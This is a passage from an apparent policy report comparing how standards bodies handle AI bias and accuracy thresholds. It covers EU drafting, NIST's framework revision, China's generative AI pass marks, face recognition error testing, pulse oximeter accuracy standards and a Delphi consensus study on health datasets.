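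It is less clear how much the EU gained by writing its own bias standard. JTC 21 was already drafting it when ISO and IEC published TS 12791 in October 2024. Two years later, the European draft has largely the same core as the international text. Its main additions are the list of characteristics from the EU Charter and a requirement that providers show their systems are acceptable. Both are valuable to the people affected, but providers still choose the metric and how large a gap between groups to accept.

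The European programme's 2024 dashboard lists a possible document on how to define accuracy thresholds, and records the working group's decision to cover the subject in the trustworthiness framework instead. But the accuracy part of that framework is now one of its two least advanced parts.

### What happened to NIST's framework

Guidance from a government agency can change when the government changes. On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan instructing NIST to revise its voluntary risk management framework. A notice on the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says the revision is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

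The instruction affects the framework's account of fairness, which mentions "equality and equity" as well as harmful bias and discrimination. NIST could delete "equity" and keep the advice on testing for bias, or it could cut much more. It had already dropped the word from its digital identity guidelines. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that "equity" appeared more than 30 times in the first two drafts but not in the final version, which took four years and drew 6,000 public comments. The 2017 edition hadn't used the word either.

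On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of the new framework, now called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2026). *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) explains that the name changed because the administration wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". The draft keeps the old structure and all 72 subcategories, and adds material on generative AI and agents. Organisations that follow the 2023 version shouldn't need to change much. NIST is accepting comments until 8 February 2027.

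The practical effect may therefore be small for companies that already test for bias. Those that don't were never required to, and the US government now encourages them less to start. A harmonised European standard would be harder to undo in this way. The Commission can withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal, but providers would still have to meet Article 10, which only the EU's legislators can repeal.

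### China's pass marks

China has done what European drafters have avoided and put numbers in a general standard. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public, and has applied since November 2025. A national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, prepared it from a technical document that the committee had issued in February 2024. It contains the following tests, among others:

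| What the provider checks | How much | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A source of data, before and after collecting from it | A sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items drawn at random | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% pass |
| The service's answers to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% pass |

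An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes content that might undermine state power. The second covers discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health. Other risks include breaches of trade secrets and privacy. The provider must also test the service on questions it ought to answer, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them. This stops a provider from passing the other tests with a service that refuses nearly everything.

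The figures work well statistically. A provider needs 3,840 of the 4,000 sampled items to pass. If 95% of its training data were acceptable, it would expect 3,800 to pass, and its chance of reaching 3,840 would be only about one in 500. If 97% were acceptable, it would almost certainly succeed. The sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset, so a company with a billion items can use the same sample size as one with a million.

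People have to judge whether each item passes. If two readers disagree about 2% of the items, one may find a pass rate of 97% and the other 95%, with the required rate falling between them. The committee wrote the list of risks, and the provider's own staff or a firm it hires reads the items. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then decides whether to register the service. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as voluntary, but a provider that ignores it will find registration difficult. The regulator had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024, so the required pass rates have not stopped companies from launching products.

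The standard's measure is the wrong one for bias, though, because it applies to one item at a time, while most of the problems that Article 10 of the AI Act addresses appear only when someone compares many items. A collection of CVs could pass with a perfect score even if almost all of them came from men, and so could a set of hiring records in which the employer had rejected every applicant over 55. The test of answers has the same limitation, since a tool that gave women slightly lower scores than men might never produce an offensive sentence.

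China could set the numbers quickly because the state had already decided what was unacceptable and did not need companies, unions and consumer groups to agree. JTC 21 could copy the sampling method for a narrower purpose, such as checking how many labels are wrong, but not the way China arrived at its list of risks.

India's telecommunications standards body has tried to apply thresholds to fairness itself. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes the body's standard as a questionnaire about the risk of bias, followed by thresholds for identifying unfair bias and then tests. The thresholds are meant to help developers set benchmarks for their own testing, so they seem to leave developers more freedom than China's pass marks do.

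### Face recognition: a common measure and no limit

When face recognition software compares two photographs, it can mistake two people for the same person (a false match) or one person for two (a false non-match). Testers can count both kinds of mistake for each group if they know who is in the photographs.

For NIST's 2019 report *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. In comparisons of two photographs, the rates were usually highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rates were also higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian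 faces, which suggests that the choice of training data matters. False non-matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

The most accurate algorithms also had some of the smallest differences in error rates between groups, so a buyer could often reduce those differences without accepting more errors overall. NIST has since made the test continuous. Developers submit new algorithms, and the agency publishes error rates by age, sex and region of birth. Anyone can compare how products perform on the same photographs, but nobody can yet compare hiring tools on shared data in this way.

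ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 standardizes this kind of test. It covers how to assign people to groups, including by measurable features such as skin tone, how to compare error rates between the groups, and what to report. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable difference.

Even without a limit, the experts had to agree on a good deal. Suppose that an algorithm wrongly matches 10, 20, 40 and 80 pairs of photographs per million in four groups. The worst rate is 8 times the best. But the best group may have almost no false matches, in which case this ratio becomes enormous and depends heavily on chance. In *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (2022), Grother proposed dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the groups instead:

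80 ÷ (10 × 20 × 40 × 80)<sup>1/4</sup> = 80 ÷ 28.3 = 2.8

Both figures describe the same algorithm, so a vendor free to choose would advertise 2.8 and a critic would quote 8. New York's auditors similarly got different ratios by choosing different comparison groups. A standard that specifies the formula settles which figure to use, even if nobody agrees on a limit.

A British case shows what can happen when the limit is left open. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, tested the algorithm that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had ordered a stricter setting, which greatly reduced the gap, but reversed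 the order after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

The police knew the size of the gap and chose the setting that gave them more leads. Only a law, a regulator or a court, not a measurement standard, could have required a different choice. But the published figures let the public see what the police had chosen. Similar figures for CV-sorting tools would tell applicants considerably more than they can learn today.

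### Pulse oximeters: a test that hid the gap

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light. To test a device, researchers give healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen and compare each reading with the oxygen level in a sample of arterial blood.

The international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, combines all the differences into one number, the root mean square error:

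error = √[sum of (reading − blood value)² ÷ number of readings]

The 2017 edition requires a root mean square error of no more than 4 percentage points for all the volunteers together. This limit resembles the objective, repeatable pass mark that the Commission would like for AI, but a device can meet it while being much less accurate for some people. Suppose 80% of the readings come from people with light skin and have an error of 2 points, and the other 20% come from people with dark skin and have an error of 8 points. The overall error is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64), or exactly 4 points, so the device passes even though its errors are four times as large for people with dark skin.

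Squaring the differences also hides whether readings were too high or too low. A falsely low reading may lead to unnecessary oxygen, while a falsely high one can make a patient in danger look safe.

As early as 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported that oximeters were less reliable in black patients on ventilators. The problem received much more attention after Michael Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in 2020. They looked at hospital patients whose oximeters showed a reassuring 92% to 96%. Blood samples showed that the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

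These errors affected treatment. Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues (2022) estimated when each Covid-19 patient's true oxygen level had fallen low enough for the patient to qualify for certain treatments. At any given time, doctors were 29% less likely to recognise eligibility in black patients than in white patients. The study used a statistical model to estimate many of the true levels, so the exact figure is less certain than Sjoding's.

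The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed a much stricter test in January 2025. The table compares it with the agency's advice from 2013.

| | 2013 advice | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Skin tone | At least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the volunteers if that is more | At least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands |
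| How to determine skin tone | No set method | A chart of ten shades, and an instrument that measures colour |
| Largest difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | 1.5 points at oxygen levels above 85%, and 3.5 points at lower levels |

The draft is the clearest example among these cases of a regulator limiting the difference between groups. The agency could defend the numbers because doctors know how they treat patients at each oxygen level. An error of 1 point rarely changes treatment, but an error of 5 points can affect whether a patient is sent home. The limit is also stricter in the range where most patients' readings fall.

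The stricter test has drawbacks. A manufacturer needs 15 times as many volunteers as before, which is harder for a small firm. Healthy volunteers in a laboratory also differ from patients in intensive care, whose circulation may be poor, so a device could pass the test and still perform less well in hospital. The agency's guidance is only a recommendation, even in its final form. The agency invited comments on the draft, and ISO and IEC have been revising their own standard.

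The European drafters can learn as much from the old test as from the new one. The old test had a clear threshold, a reproducible method and a true value to compare with. Yet for decades, devices passed it despite a serious difference in accuracy between skin tones, because manufacturers didn't have to report results by skin tone and tested so few people with dark skin. A European accuracy standard that applied its pass mark only to everyone's combined results would repeat this mistake.

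### Voting on health datasets

The fourth approach changes how experts reach agreement. STANDING Together, an international project led from Britain, aimed to produce recommendations on bias in datasets used for medical AI. Joseph Alderman and colleagues describe the work in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024).

The researchers reviewed earlier publications and surveyed people in the field to draw up 32 candidate recommendations. They then used the Delphi method, in which participants vote and comment on each item separately, see how the group responded, and vote again on a revised version. The voting had three online rounds and a final in-person meeting, and 194 people from 25 countries took part. The researchers also held a public consultation and interviewed people in several countries. In total, more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

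The process produced 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for dataset creators, who should document details such as where the data came from, which groups are missing and any known biases. The other 11 are for people who use the datasets to build or test AI. They should identify the groups at risk, compare the system's performance across those groups, and report any limitations they can't remove.

Almost the same number of people voted as were eligible for JTC 21's survey of its members and observers (195). A group of that size can agree on a text about bias in data, which suggests that JTC 21's problem isn't simply its size. The method helps because people can vote without having to argue with the most forceful participants, and an item with enough support can go forward even if a few people keep objecting. In a standards committee, the drafters have to deal with each sustained objection on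 an important issue.

Agreement was also easier to reach because the recommendations are less demanding. They contain no thresholds and are meant to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist, and nobody loses access to a market by ignoring them. The 194 participants might have needed more than three rounds if they had been voting on how much worse a system may perform for a minority, with legal consequences for their employers.

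JTC 21 could run a Delphi study before drafting a disputed clause, for example on which metrics a provider of hiring tools must report. The study couldn't replace JTC 21's procedure, because the rules require national bodies to decide. But if 90% of the experts supported reporting error rates for each group and only 40% supported a fixed limit, the drafters would know which part to write first. Publishing the percentages would also show outsiders where the experts disagree, which they can now only infer from missed deadlines.

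### A true value to compare with

Biometrics and pulse oximetry were easier to standardize mainly because testers can find out the right answer. They can establish whether two photographs show the same person, and a blood sample gives the patient's oxygen level. Neither answer depends on the output of an earlier face recognition system or oximeter. When testers find a gap between groups, the manufacturer can question the sample or the equipment, but it can hardly argue that the groups really differ in what is being measured.

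Much of the argument about metrics also disappears when there is a reliable true value. People want each oximeter reading to be right, and nobody wants the average reading to be the same for every group, which would be the equivalent of demographic parity. In hiring, people disagree about whether equal selection rates or equal error rates matter more, partly because they don't trust the records of who was qualified.

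Some high-risk AI systems, like oximeters, can be checked against a correct answer. A biopsy can confirm many of the tumours that an image-reading system finds, and a careful transcript shows what a speech recognition system should have written. Credit scoring can be checked only in part, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it turned down would have. An employer likewise doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and even for the people it hires, "good at the job" is usually a manager's opinion.
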